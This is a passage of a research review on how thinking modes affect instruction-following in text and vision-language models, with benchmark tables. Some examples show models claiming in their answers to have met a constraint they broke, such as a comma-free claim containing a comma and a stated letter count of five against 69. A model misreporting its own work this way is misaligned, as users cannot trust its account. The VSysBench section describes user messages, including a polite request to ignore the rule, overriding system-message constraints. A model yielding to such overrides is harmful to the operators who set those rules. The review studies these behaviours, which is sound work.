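A next step is to reward a model for meeting constraints and let it learn what kind of reasoning helps. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, another text-only study. They focused on complex instructions, where working out what to do is part of the task. For example, a shop might ask a model to answer a positive customer review with one sentence of thanks, and a negative one with an apology followed by three bullet points. The model has to classify the review before it can follow the right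 constraints.

Qin and colleagues found that simply asking for reasoning made most ordinary models worse at following instructions, although reasoning should help. They attribute this to superficial reasoning. A model usually has to work through a maths problem to reach the answer, but it can start writing a letter or a summary immediately, and its earlier training has taught it to do so. When told to think first, it paraphrases the request in a few sentences, often leaves out a condition, and then relies on the incomplete version. On ComplexBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote an average of only 80 tokens of reasoning.

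Models that had already learned to reason, by contrast, followed instructions better on average when they reasoned. The researchers tested them normally and then with an empty thinking block, which made them skip the trace. Averaged over seven instruction-following benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.19 with its trace and 80.83 without it, and QwQ-32B scored 84.16 and 67.79. R1's score on IFEval was 89.65 either way, so its gain came from other benchmarks, including ComplexBench, where it rose from 78.63 to 86.24. These results provide the comparison with direct answers that was missing from Fu and colleagues' main scores, though on different benchmarks. But unlike the Qwen3 models, QwQ-32B may never have learned to answer after an empty block, so some of its 16-point drop could come from the unfamiliar format.

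Qin and colleagues built a set of 13,000 complex instructions in Chinese and English to teach ordinary models to reason more usefully. Each instruction came with a way to check the answer, either a short program or a list of yes-or-no questions for a judge model. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on these instructions and an equal number of maths problems.

For the complex instructions, the reward had two parts. An output earned +1 if it put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, and −1 otherwise. If the markers were right, the answer earned another +2 for meeting every constraint that applied, −2 for meeting none, and otherwise the fraction it met. An answer that met two of three constraints earned about 1.67 in total, while one that met all three earned 3. In the shop example, only the constraints for the relevant kind of review would count.

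A model can meet constraints without its reasoning having helped, so the researchers added a filter. For each instruction, the model also produced direct answers, with an empty reasoning trace. The formula kept an instruction in that training step only if the best reasoned answer scored at least as well as the worst direct one. This test is too weak to support the researchers' claim that the reasoning they kept is guaranteed to have improved adherence. They also trained the models to imitate expert answers with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, partly to keep them from satisfying the constraints with awkward text.

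The table shows average scores on the seven benchmarks for the three models that had no previous reasoning training.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning prompt | Reasoning after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.61 | 38.81 | 62.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.58 | 68.28 | 73.44 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 68.58 | 57.47 | 68.68 |

Before training, the reasoning prompt greatly lowered the smallest model's score. After training, the model scored almost 12 points above its original direct answers. The other two models recovered what they had lost under the reasoning prompt, but ended less than a point above their original direct answers. Even the large gain may not be due mainly to reasoning, because fine-tuning the smallest model on expert responses to the same instructions, without reinforcement learning, raised its average by 9.06 points. The researchers did not train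 a model with the same rewards but no reasoning trace, which would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effect of training.

The 7B model improved most clearly on instructions with dependent steps, the kind that motivated the study. Its ComplexBench score on these rose from 70.96 to 76.18, compared with a rise from 85.85 to 86.57 on instructions that only listed several requirements. Training on the maths problems alone also raised its seven-benchmark average with the reasoning prompt from 68.28 to 72.12, although Fu and colleagues found that mathematics training usually weakened adherence.

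Results on simple, exact constraints were less encouraging. The averages use IFEval's loose version, which forgives some extra lines and asterisks. On prompt-level strict accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 70.98% with direct answers to 56.19% after training, and the 1.5B model fell from 42.51% to 33.64%, though Ministral-8B-Instruct improved from 53.97% to 66.91%. The 7B model still scored 70.06% on the loose version after training, so many of its new failures probably came from added lines or formatting.

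An example that Qin and colleagues chose at random from the trained 7B model's answers shows both problems. The task was to summarize the life of a medieval count without using commas. In its trace, the model wrote that it needed to check for commas and replace them. The summary still contains many, the first after "Born around 1120", and ends with an unrequested statement that it avoids commas, which also contains one. Training had taught the model to mention the check but had not ensured that the model carried it out.

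*Light-IF* discouraged quick restatements of the task by giving correct answers a higher reward if they were longer, up to a limit. According to its abstract, the resulting 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek-R1 on instruction-following benchmarks. *LogicIF* (2025), which tests text-only models on instructions with complicated logic, also found that thinking could help large models, because they either reached the answer or planned the steps in the trace.

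### Reasoning that ends up in the answer

All the evidence discussed so far is text-only. The best multimodal evidence for this view comes from *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studied what happens to the visible answer when a vision-language model's thinking mode is off. Its benchmark, PatternEval, has 2,415 prompts with images. Of these, 1,181 concern perception, such as recognising or locating objects, 579 involve reading text and charts, and 655 require knowledge or reasoning. The researchers tested each of 25 model configurations, from several developers, on the same prompts with and without thinking.

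A judge model, Seed-2.0-Pro, looked at the image and the final answer but not at any separate trace. It checked for four kinds of failure:

- **Chain-of-thought leakage:** the answer contains working that should have stayed hidden, such as "let me look first", a false start or a correction.
- **Response repetition:** the answer needlessly repeats a sentence, a point or a conclusion.
- **Logical contradiction:** the answer makes two incompatible claims and leaves both standing.
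- **Performative reasoning:** the answer looks like an analysis but gives no real support for its conclusion, for instance by appealing to "visual characteristics" without naming any.

In all 25 configurations, a larger share of answers had at least one of these failures when thinking was off. The gap was more than 20 percentage points in 17 of them. The table shows six configurations, including Kimi-K2.6, which had the largest gap at 48.64 points.

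| Model | Any failure, thinking off | Any failure, thinking on | Leakage, thinking off | Leakage, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49.63% | 0.99% | 47.39% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.03% | 4.82% | 25.83% | 0.35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.06% | 3.55% | 18.93% | 1.93% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 6.94% | 3.13% | 4.51% | 2.09% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.04% | 0.78% | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.94% | 68.99% | 32.22% | 13.50% |

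Leakage accounts for most of the difference in the models with large gaps, and the judge is fairly reliable on it. Wang and colleagues compared several candidate judges with human labels on 2,500 responses, using F1, a score out of 100% that falls when a judge misses failures or reports false ones. The candidates scored between 90.2% and 95.3% on leakage and between 81.6% and 88.2% on repetition. They did much worse on contradiction and performative reasoning, where none exceeded 65%. Several models had slightly more performative reasoning with thinking on, but the judges are too unreliable on that label for small differences to mean much.

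Differences in answer length don't explain the whole gap between thinking on and thinking off. Longer answers had more failures in both modes, but the gap remained among answers of similar length. In the longest sixth of answers, about 56% of correct answers had a failure with thinking off, compared with 22% with it on.

### Penalising the leaks

Wang and colleagues also tried to eliminate the failures through training. They applied reinforcement learning to the 4B and 8B Instruct variants of Qwen3-VL, using 44,200 multimodal prompts in mathematics, logic and document reading. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. The other, PatternRL, also used a second model to detect the four failures and slightly reduced the reward for each one detected.

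A correct answer started with a reward of 1. Leakage and repetition each reduced the reward by 0.05, and contradiction and performative reasoning by 0.02, up to a total reduction of 0.1. To save computing time, the software checked only about 60% of answers for these failures. Incorrect answers always earned zero, so a model gained nothing by avoiding these failures if its answer was wrong.

| Model or training | 4B: any failure | 4B: accuracy | 8B: any failure | 8B: accuracy |
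|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 44.22% | 45.71% | 36.77% | 49.37% |
| Reward for correctness only | 51.55% | 48.05% | 44.33% | 50.57% |
| PatternRL | 38.47% | 47.30% | 29.98% | 50.71% |
| Thinking, for reference | 21.78% | 45.20% | 15.98% | 47.55% |

Rewarding correctness alone made the answers more accurate and less tidy. Fu and colleagues found something similar in text-only models, but the models trained here answer without a separate reasoning trace. If working through a problem makes a correct answer more likely, this reward encourages these models to include their working in the answer, since they have nowhere else to put it.

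Compared with training that rewarded correctness alone, PatternRL reduced the failure rate by 13.08 points for the 4B model and 14.35 for the 8B model. More than half of each reduction only reversed the harm from correctness-only training. Compared with the original models, failure rates fell by 5.75 and 6.79 points. Both models still failed far more often than their thinking counterparts, so a small penalty did not replace a separate reasoning trace. PatternRL's average accuracy on ten other benchmarks was also lower than that of correctness-only training, by 1.87 points for the 4B model and 0.70 for the 8B model.

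### How much PatternEval proves

The size of these gaps depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues chose the prompts. They generated answers to a large pool of image questions and looked for recurring failures, "with particular attention to difficult non-thinking responses". They then added related prompts. A collection built around the failures of direct answers will make direct answers look bad. The researchers call it a stress test and say it does not measure how often these failures occur in normal use.

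The results by category suggest that the gap could be much smaller on easier questions. On the general reasoning questions, 87.78% of Kimi-K2.6's answers had a failure with thinking off, compared with 1.47% with it on. On questions that only required recognising what was in a picture, the figures were 3.15% and 0.29%. The selection of prompts is less likely to explain why the gap was in the same direction for all 25 configurations, although prompts that cause one model to fail when it answers directly may well do the same to another.

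PatternEval also doesn't measure adherence. Its four labels describe habits that hardly any user would want, whether or not the prompt mentions them. The judge's instructions don't treat length alone as a failure, and they don't include checks for whether the answer kept to a word limit or avoided a banned word. A 200-word reply with none of the four habits would pass even if the prompt requested 50 words, while a reply that met every constraint in the prompt would fail if it began "let me look at this image first". The researchers also reduced the number of prompts from categories dominated by checks of a fixed answer format, the closest thing in their pool to a test of explicit constraints.

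The leakage label favours thinking mode almost by definition, because a false start counts as a failure in the answer but isn't scored in the trace. This is a real advantage for users, who have to read only the answer. But it shows only that the model put its working in a better place, not that the working helped it follow instructions.

PatternEval therefore counters only part of the case against reasoning. With thinking turned off, many vision-language models reason in the reply to difficult image questions, and the extra text could easily break a word limit, a JSON format or a request for the answer alone. Thinking may well help with those constraints, but the case against reasoning tends to assume that a model with thinking turned off will give a short, plain answer. PatternEval provides no evidence about commas, keywords or capital letters, or about whether a long trace makes a model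 lose track of what the user asked for. Those questions need tests that score the constraints directly, and thinking variants lead on some of those tests.

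## The case that reasoning exchanges one kind of error for another

A benchmark score is an average over many kinds of constraint. If thinking helps a model reach a minimum length but makes it more likely to use a forbidden comma, the two effects can nearly cancel in the score. Senthil Kumar argues that this is what happens. If so, whether reasoning seems to help or hurt depends on which constraints the benchmark contains.

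### Small changes in the score, many changed prompts

The evidence comes from a text-only study of IFEval, published in June 2026. Senthil Kumar ran five Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on all 541 prompts, both with thinking on and with it off. The weights and prompts stayed the same, and the checking program was meant to see only the final answer.

Four Hunyuan models from Tencent served as a second family. According to the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026), the toggle in the largest model works the same way as Qwen3's.

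The table gives prompt-level strict accuracy. "Gained" is the share of prompts that passed only with thinking on, and "lost" is the share that passed only with it off.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change in points | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48% | 58.96% | −3.52 | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 70.61% | −2.40 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05% | 73.75% | −1.30 | 5.2% | 6.5% |
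| Qwen3-14B | 76.52% | 75.97% | −0.55 | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16% | 73.94% | −2.22 | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06% | 49.72% | +1.66 | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37% | 64.70% | +3.33 | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40% | 63.40% | 0.00 | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98% | 72.46% | +1.48 | 10.4% | 8.5% |

Every Qwen3 model did slightly worse with thinking on, while three Hunyuan models did better and one stayed level. Outcomes changed on 10 to 20% of prompts for Qwen3 and 19 to 24% for Hunyuan, far more than the net changes in score.

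Qwen3-8B passed about 406 of the 541 prompts without thinking. With thinking on, it failed about 35 of those and passed about 28 others, for a total of 399. The score fell by only seven prompts, but 63 changed outcome. For Hunyuan-7B, about 127 prompts changed outcome and the score stayed the same.

These changes don't prove that reasoning exchanges one kind of error for another. Anything that makes a model write a different answer will move some borderline prompts from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. If each of Qwen3-8B's 63 changed prompts had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 28 would occur about 45% of the time. For the argument to hold, the gains and losses must fall on different kinds of constraint.

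### Planning and Precision

Senthil Kumar therefore looked at how thinking changed Qwen3's pass rate on each of IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint. The pass rate consistently fell on nine kinds, which became the Precision group. It mostly rose or held steady on five others that required counting or coordination across the whole answer, and these became the Planning group. The remaining 11 were labelled Neutral.

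| Group | Kinds of constraint |
|---|---|
| Planning (5) | Number of words; how often a letter appears; minimum number of highlighted passages; number of placeholders to fill in; a set number of paragraphs, one of them starting with a given word |
| Precision (9) | All capitals; all lowercase; no commas; whole answer in quotation marks; fixed closing phrase; repeat the request first; two responses with a set separator; a postscript; reply in a given language |
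| Neutral (11) | Number of paragraphs, sentences, bullet points or sections; JSON; a title; forbidden words; required keywords; how often a keyword appears; how many words are in capitals; choice from fixed answers |

The proposed explanation is that a reasoning trace lets the model plan. If a user wants two poems with at least 300 words in total, the model can decide in advance to write 150 for each. But the model has to obey a ban on commas in every sentence, and a single comma is enough to fail. Across the five Qwen3 models, the pass rate rose by 5.3 points for Planning constraints and 0.6 points for Neutral ones, but fell by 8.5 points for Precision constraints.

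Thinking often hurt even for Planning constraints. In one tally of 773 such cases across the Qwen3 models, thinking turned 73 failures into passes and 39 passes into failures. Planning an answer doesn't guarantee that the model carries out the plan. Qwen3-4B had to write a staff evaluation form using the letter i fewer than six times. In the trace, it went through its planned headings letter by letter and settled on a total of five. It stated that total at the end of its answer, but the answer contained 69.

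The group names also fit the constraints less well than they first appear to. Counting sentences or bullet points across an answer seems to need as much planning as counting highlighted passages, yet the sentence and bullet-point constraints are classed as Neutral. The ban on certain words is also Neutral, although a forbidden word can spoil an answer just as a comma can. Someone who knew only the group definitions could not reliably predict which group a new constraint would belong to.

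Li and colleagues read individual answers and found a different split between the constraints that reasoning helps and those it hurts. In their examples, reasoning helped models put quotation marks around the whole output and use an exact ending, both of which are Precision constraints here. It hurt compliance with word limits, a Planning constraint, among other things. Li and colleagues prompted models to reason instead of using a toggle, which may explain the difference. In both studies the average hides opposite effects, but the constraints that benefit differ.

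### The check on a second family

Because Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, those results cannot confirm the grouping. Putting the constraints that got worse into one group guarantees that the group's average will be negative, even if the differences are only noise. The Hunyuan results are the test of the grouping, because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before applying them to these models.

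| Change in points | Hunyuan-1.8B | Hunyuan-4B | Hunyuan-7B | Hunyuan-A13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

With thinking on, all four models improved on Planning constraints and got worse on Precision constraints, although none had a lower overall prompt-level score. This is good evidence that the split in the Qwen3 results is more than noise. But the four models come from one developer and answered the same 541 prompts, so they are not four independent confirmations. The figures also give each kind of constraint equal weight, however rare it is. If one of the five Planning kinds appeared in only ten prompts, a single changed answer would move the Planning figure by two points.

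For Hunyuan-A13B, the measured effect of thinking also depends on which constraints are included. Thinking raises the model's average score by about 2.0 points across all 25 kinds. Without the five Planning kinds, thinking lowers the average by 1.5 points. Without the nine Precision kinds, the gain is 7.3 points. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one tested more word counts and the other more comma bans.

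This could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Seven of the 15 constraint types in MathIF, Fu and colleagues' benchmark, are on the Precision list, so reasoning models should look worse there than on a test made up mostly of word counts. By contrast, Qwen3 models score higher on *Inverse IFEval* (2025) when thinking is on. This text-only test uses instructions that go against training habits, such as telling a model to write code without comments.

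### A problem with the settings

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, whereas sampling picks partly by chance. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding throughout. Qwen's *Quickstart*, the developer's own guide to these models, warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions".

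The developer's own IFEval scores, in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, come from the recommended sampling settings. They favour thinking at all five sizes.

| Model | Change with thinking, greedy decoding | Change with thinking, recommended sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.52 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.40 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.30 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.55 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.22 | +1.8 |

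Decoding may not be the only difference between the two evaluations, since Senthil Kumar's scores for Qwen3 are lower than the developer's in both modes, by 6 to 8 points with thinking off and by 9 to 14 with it on. Still, the small aggregate loss for Qwen3 is not settled. Tencent's own scores for Hunyuan-A13B are also much higher than Senthil Kumar's, at 84.7 with thinking and 84.4 without, but the difference between modes is in the same direction in both sets of scores.

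Greedy decoding can fail badly, as a newer text-only benchmark shows. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations of four to ten user turns with up to three constraints that a program can check. With thinking on and greedy decoding, Qwen3.5 9B fell into repetition and used up its output allowance on 907 of 1,245 tasks (73%), compared with 2.1% under the recommended settings.

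Something similar on a smaller scale could have produced part of the split between Planning and Precision. The five Qwen3 models were tested on 4,170 constraints, but one of Senthil Kumar's later analyses covers only the 3,868 with valid thinking traces and doesn't explain the gap. Some of the missing traces may never have ended. In a follow-up experiment, the code deleted a trace only if it had a closing marker, so an unfinished trace would have been checked as if it were the answer. A long trace would break a comma ban or a lowercase rule but easily meet a 300-word minimum. This is a conjecture, although it fits the finding that the Precision loss shrinks greatly among answers of similar length. The Hunyuan check would not rule it out, because those models ran with the same decoding and scoring.

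With the recommended settings, Xu and colleagues found that thinking raised the share of tasks on which the model met every constraint from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. Their constraints include placing a keyword at an exact word position and keeping the length within a range, so many need both a plan and exact wording. Gains this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking causes about as many errors as it fixes, unless most of the constraints happen to be the kind that thinking helps. A breakdown by constraint type, with thinking on and off, would show whether they are.

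There is also evidence against the Planning half of the claim. On LengthCtrl, the Qwen team's in-house test of how close creative writing comes to a target length, Qwen3-32B scored 73.5 with thinking and 87.3 without. If traces generally helped models plan length, the score with thinking should have been higher. IFEval's word counts are easier to satisfy because they set a minimum or a maximum, and a model can meet a minimum just by writing more. The Qwen result may not hold for other model families, since Hunyuan-A13B scored 55.4 with thinking and 53.9 without on Tencent's own test of the same name.

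### What the view predicts for images

A vision-language model writes its answer with a language model, so the same split should appear when the prompt includes a picture. Reasoning should help the model describe a photograph in at least 300 words with three highlighted passages, but make it worse at writing a lowercase caption without commas. The overall score could rise or fall, depending on how many instructions of each kind the benchmark contains.

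But visual constraints, such as naming only the objects to the left of a lamp, belong to neither group. Thinking could make a model better or worse at reading the image, independently of how it affects counting and form.

Reasoning can raise accuracy on some visual tasks and lower it on others. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares thinking and non-thinking modes across 12 open models. With thinking, average accuracy rose from 27.1% to 41.0% on counting colours and from 58.8% to 72.6% on a packaging task. It fell from 29.2% to 20.2% on judging volume and from 55.8% to 48.4% on counting visible floors. These scores measure whether answers are right, not whether they follow instructions, so they make it plausible that reasoning exchanges one kind of instruction-following error for another, but they don't test it.

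A direct test would add IFEval's constraints to image prompts and switch thinking on and off in one model, using the developer's recommended sampling settings. It would keep Senthil Kumar's constraint groups unchanged and report results for each kind of constraint separately. If scores on Planning and Precision constraints both rose or both fell with thinking on, the view that reasoning exchanges one kind of error for another would be wrong for image prompts, even if the overall score hardly changed.

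## What paired tests on vision-language models show

Several research teams have given the thinking and non-thinking forms of a vision-language model the same prompts with images or video. The thinking form usually follows instructions better, by a fraction of a point to more than 12 points, but there are exceptions, especially among Claude models. None of the teams reports separate results for IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint, so their results can't show whether gains on Planning constraints hide losses on Precision constraints.

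### Twelve pairs on MIA-Bench

The largest set of pairs comes from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, for which the Qwen team ran MIA-Bench on six sizes of Qwen3-VL and six models from other companies. Scores are percentages of the available points, and the benchmark's standard judge is GPT-4o.

| Model | What the pair compares | Thinking | Non-thinking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Separate variants | 85.6 | 83.6 | +2.0 |
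| Qwen3-VL-4B | Separate variants | 91.0 | 89.7 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Separate variants | 91.5 | 91.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Separate variants | 91.6 | 91.2 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Separate variants | 92.3 | 91.8 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | Separate variants | 92.7 | 91.3 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking, and a thinking budget of 128 | 92.3 | 91.3 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking on and off | 91.1 | 90.6 | +0.5 |
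| Claude Opus 4.1 | Thinking on and off | 91.2 | 90.0 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | High and minimal effort | 92.4 | 92.6 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | High and minimal effort | 92.0 | 92.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | High and minimal effort | 89.9 | 89.6 | +0.3 |

Thinking leads in ten of the 12 pairs. Its average lead is 1.0 points for Qwen3-VL and 0.4 points for the other models.

The Qwen rows compare models with different weights, so training may explain part of their gaps. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports that users can't turn off reasoning in the thinking version of Qwen3-VL, so it used the instruct version for direct answers. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rows may not be true on-off comparisons either. A minimal setting can amount to no reasoning, and the same study found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced no thinking tokens at its lowest setting. But if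 GPT-5 still reasoned a little at minimal effort, the table understates how much reasoning helps or hurts it.

### How much a one-point gap means

MIA-Bench has 400 prompts worth ten points each, for a total of 4,000 points. The gap of 0.4 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B equals 16 of these points, or meeting eight more two-point requirements. Qian and colleagues found that scores vary by around 1% between runs. Seven of the 12 gaps are smaller than that, and four are larger, all with higher scores for thinking.

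Changing the judge can also shift scores by more than most of these gaps. Qian and colleagues scored eight models with four judges, all versions of GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o's score ranged from 81.36 to 90.97 depending on the judge. The researchers describe the ranking as stable, but most of the models were several points apart, and the closest two, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, changed places. LLaVA led by 0.2 to 1.2 points under three judges and trailed by 0.5 under the fourth.

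The direction of the gaps is more informative than the size of any one gap. If thinking had an even chance of leading in each pair, it would lead in ten or more of the 12 about 2% of the time. The pairs aren't independent, since they all use the same 400 prompts and half of them come from one model family, so the 2% figure overstates the evidence. A small advantage for thinking is still the most likely explanation.

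That advantage may have little to do with obeying constraints. MIA-Bench gives the most weight to description, so a model that reads the picture better will score higher even if it is no better at keeping to word limits. The Qwen team also ran HallusionBench, which tests whether models misread or misjudge images. All 12 thinking models scored higher on it than their counterparts, by 2.8 to 19.1 points.

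With more reasoning, the GPT-5 models gained 12.0, 7.3 and 19.1 points on HallusionBench, but their MIA-Bench scores barely changed. They may have described the pictures better but broken more format rules, which would fit the view that reasoning trades one kind of error for another. Or perhaps MIA-Bench's pictures are easy to read without much reasoning. Scores for each kind of requirement would help to distinguish these explanations. The breakdown the Qwen team describes compares its largest thinking model with GPT-5 at high effort, with Qwen ahead by 10.0 points on mathematics and 5.0 on text, so it doesn't show how more reasoning changed GPT-5's own scores.

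Most scores are also so high and so close together that the test is unlikely to detect a subtle loss of adherence. Apart from the two for Qwen3-VL-2B, every score in the table lies between 89.6 and 92.7. Qwen3-VL-4B with thinking is only 0.2 points behind Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking, although Opus was one of the strongest models of its time.

A large loss could still show up in the table, since a model that scores 92 has plenty of room to fall. If thinking caused a model to break one more two-point requirement on a fifth of the prompts, its score would drop by four points. If it did so on only one prompt in 20, the drop would be one point, and slightly better descriptions could easily hide it. Fu and colleagues' worst text-only cases lost about 23 points of prompt-level accuracy on IFEval. A general loss on that scale should be visible unless much better descriptions made up for it.

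### Video captions

Models have much more room for improvement on tests with video captions. For *IF-VidCap*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 instructions, averaging six constraints each, for 350 short videos. An instruction might ask for only one person's actions, in order, as a JSON list.

Format and content are scored separately. For format, a language model extracts the relevant part of the caption and a script checks it. For content, a language model that sees only the caption answers true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about the video, and software compares its answers with the correct ones. A caption fails if it misstates or omits a required fact.

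Four of the models have results both with and without thinking. Each table cell gives the percentage without thinking, then with it. "Prompts" is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint of that type, and "constraints" is the average share of individual constraints met.

| Model | All, prompts | Format, prompts | Format, constraints | Content, prompts | Content, constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
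| InternVL3.5-38B | 15.43 → 20.71 | 57.79 → 59.43 | 78.92 → 80.17 | 24.93 → 31.79 | 48.20 → 54.42 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9.96 → 17.33 | 48.14 → 60.32 | 71.68 → 79.95 | 16.98 → 26.84 | 38.65 → 49.50 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 (8B) | 8.57 → 11.75 | 56.07 → 58.09 | 77.62 → 79.35 | 14.64 → 18.05 | 37.73 → 40.97 |
| VideoLLaMA3 (7B) | 10.63 → 12.21 | 47.34 → 48.64 | 71.21 → 71.69 | 18.46 → 19.93 | 40.75 → 40.65 |

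Thinking raised 19 of the 20 figures and lowered the other by 0.1 points. Li and colleagues conclude that complex tasks of this kind require reasoning.

Three of the four models improved on format by about two points or less, a difference that chance alone could easily produce between two runs with pass rates near 60% on 1,400 prompts. The fourth, InternVL3.5-8B, improved by 12 points, but it started from a low base, and its non-thinking mode may simply be poor at following formats. Without thinking, it did worse on format than MiniCPM-V 4.5, a model of the same size, yet it did slightly better than the 38-billion-parameter model in its own family once thinking was turned on.

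Without InternVL3.5-8B, the average gain is 1.7 points for format and 3.9 points for content, so thinking mainly helped the other three models get the facts of the video right. This may be because they wrote fuller captions after thinking, and fuller captions contain answers to more of the judge's questions.

Even so, format scores did not fall for any of the models. If reasoning generally made models worse at following the required format, these scores should have fallen, since a typical prompt here has several constraints. But the format score combines many kinds of constraint, so a model could still have become better at producing lists and worse at avoiding a banned word.

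### Captions for videos with sound

*OmniCap-IF* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 480 videos with sound. Its 1,920 instructions have about seven constraints each, drawn from 50 kinds, and some require the model to say when an event happens. It tested one pair, the separately trained Instruct and Thinking variants of Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B.

| Measure | Instruct | Thinking | Gap |
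|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with every constraint met | 7.24% | 14.27% | +7.03 |
| Prompts with every format constraint met | 54.64% | 67.34% | +12.70 |
| Prompts with every content constraint met | 10.83% | 19.90% | +9.07 |
| Single format constraints met | 77.37% | 84.29% | +6.92 |
| Single content constraints met | 54.19% | 64.79% | +10.60 |
| Content constraints on the picture alone | 58.13% | 65.63% | +7.50 |
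| Content constraints on the sound alone | 59.92% | 69.08% | +9.16 |
| Content constraints on picture and sound together | 49.31% | 61.58% | +12.27 |

The Thinking variant met every format constraint on about 244 more prompts than the Instruct variant, far more than chance would explain. Scoring errors are also unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues compared three candidate judge models with human judgments, and the best, GPT-5-mini, matched the human judgments on 96.12% of format checks and 94.29% of content checks.

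Better formatting alone could not have doubled the overall score, because a prompt passes only if its content is also right, and the Instruct variant's success rate on content limited the overall score to at most 10.83%. Among individual constraints, the largest gain came where the model had to combine visual and audio information, a task that multi-step reasoning may well help with.

This is the strongest multimodal result in favour of thinking variants, but it comes from a single pair of models that were trained differently. It also isn't fully independent of the IF-VidCap result. The two teams overlap and score captions in much the same way, so a flaw in the scoring method could affect both.

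### A score for obeying and being right

In all these tests, the constraints are part of the user's request. Companies that build products on a model often put their constraints in a system message, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) introduces VSysBench, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models obey such messages and still answer correctly.

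The tests use image questions with known answers from the MM-Vet v2 benchmark. GPT-5.1 wrote system messages for these questions, and 2,258 combinations remained after automatic filtering and a human check of borderline cases. The constraints in the messages fall into five categories, which are style (such as speaking as a given character), format (such as JSON or length limits), background knowledge (such as required technical terms), content control (such as banned words or rules that depend on what the picture shows), and visual processing (such as numbering each object or stating its location).

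A judge model, GPT-5-mini, gives each answer two marks between 0 and 1, *c* for complying with the constraint and *p* for answering the question correctly. The joint score over *N* answers is

JSR = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*c*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0.8] · *p*<sub>i</sub>

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that complies and earns 0.7 for correctness therefore adds 0.7 to the sum, while one that breaks the constraint adds nothing.

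Two of the benchmark's example answers get a joint score of zero. One correctly identifies an orange, but its JSON has only two of the four required coordinates. The other uses the required location tag but calls the fruit a banana.

Each combination also has a second version in which the user's message contradicts the system message, and the model should follow the system message. The table gives percentages for four of the 16 models, run with default settings.

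| Model | Compliance | Correctness | Joint score | Compliance, with conflict | Correctness, with conflict | Joint score, with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 83.3 | 36.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4 | 52.4 | 42.9 | 75.0 | 37.9 | 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 | 67.3 | 37.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9 | 46.2 | 29.7 | 8.4 | 41.5 | 3.6 |

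The conflict between the rule and the user's request hardly affected GPT-5.4's compliance, while Qwen3-VL-32B almost always followed the user's request. Even a polite request to ignore the rule reduced the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's compliance from 55.1% to 25.5%. Without a conflict, 14 of the 16 models had their lowest joint score on visual constraints, one of five categories. The other two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored lowest on background knowledge.

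The joint scores also bear on Fu and colleagues' claim that models sacrifice correctness for compliance, or the reverse. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, GPT-5.4's joint score without a conflict would be 83.5% of 48.4, or 40.4, and it is actually 40.9. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-VL-32B also exceed the score predicted this way, by less than two points. Among these prompts, then, an answer that complies is no less likely to be correct than one that doesn't.

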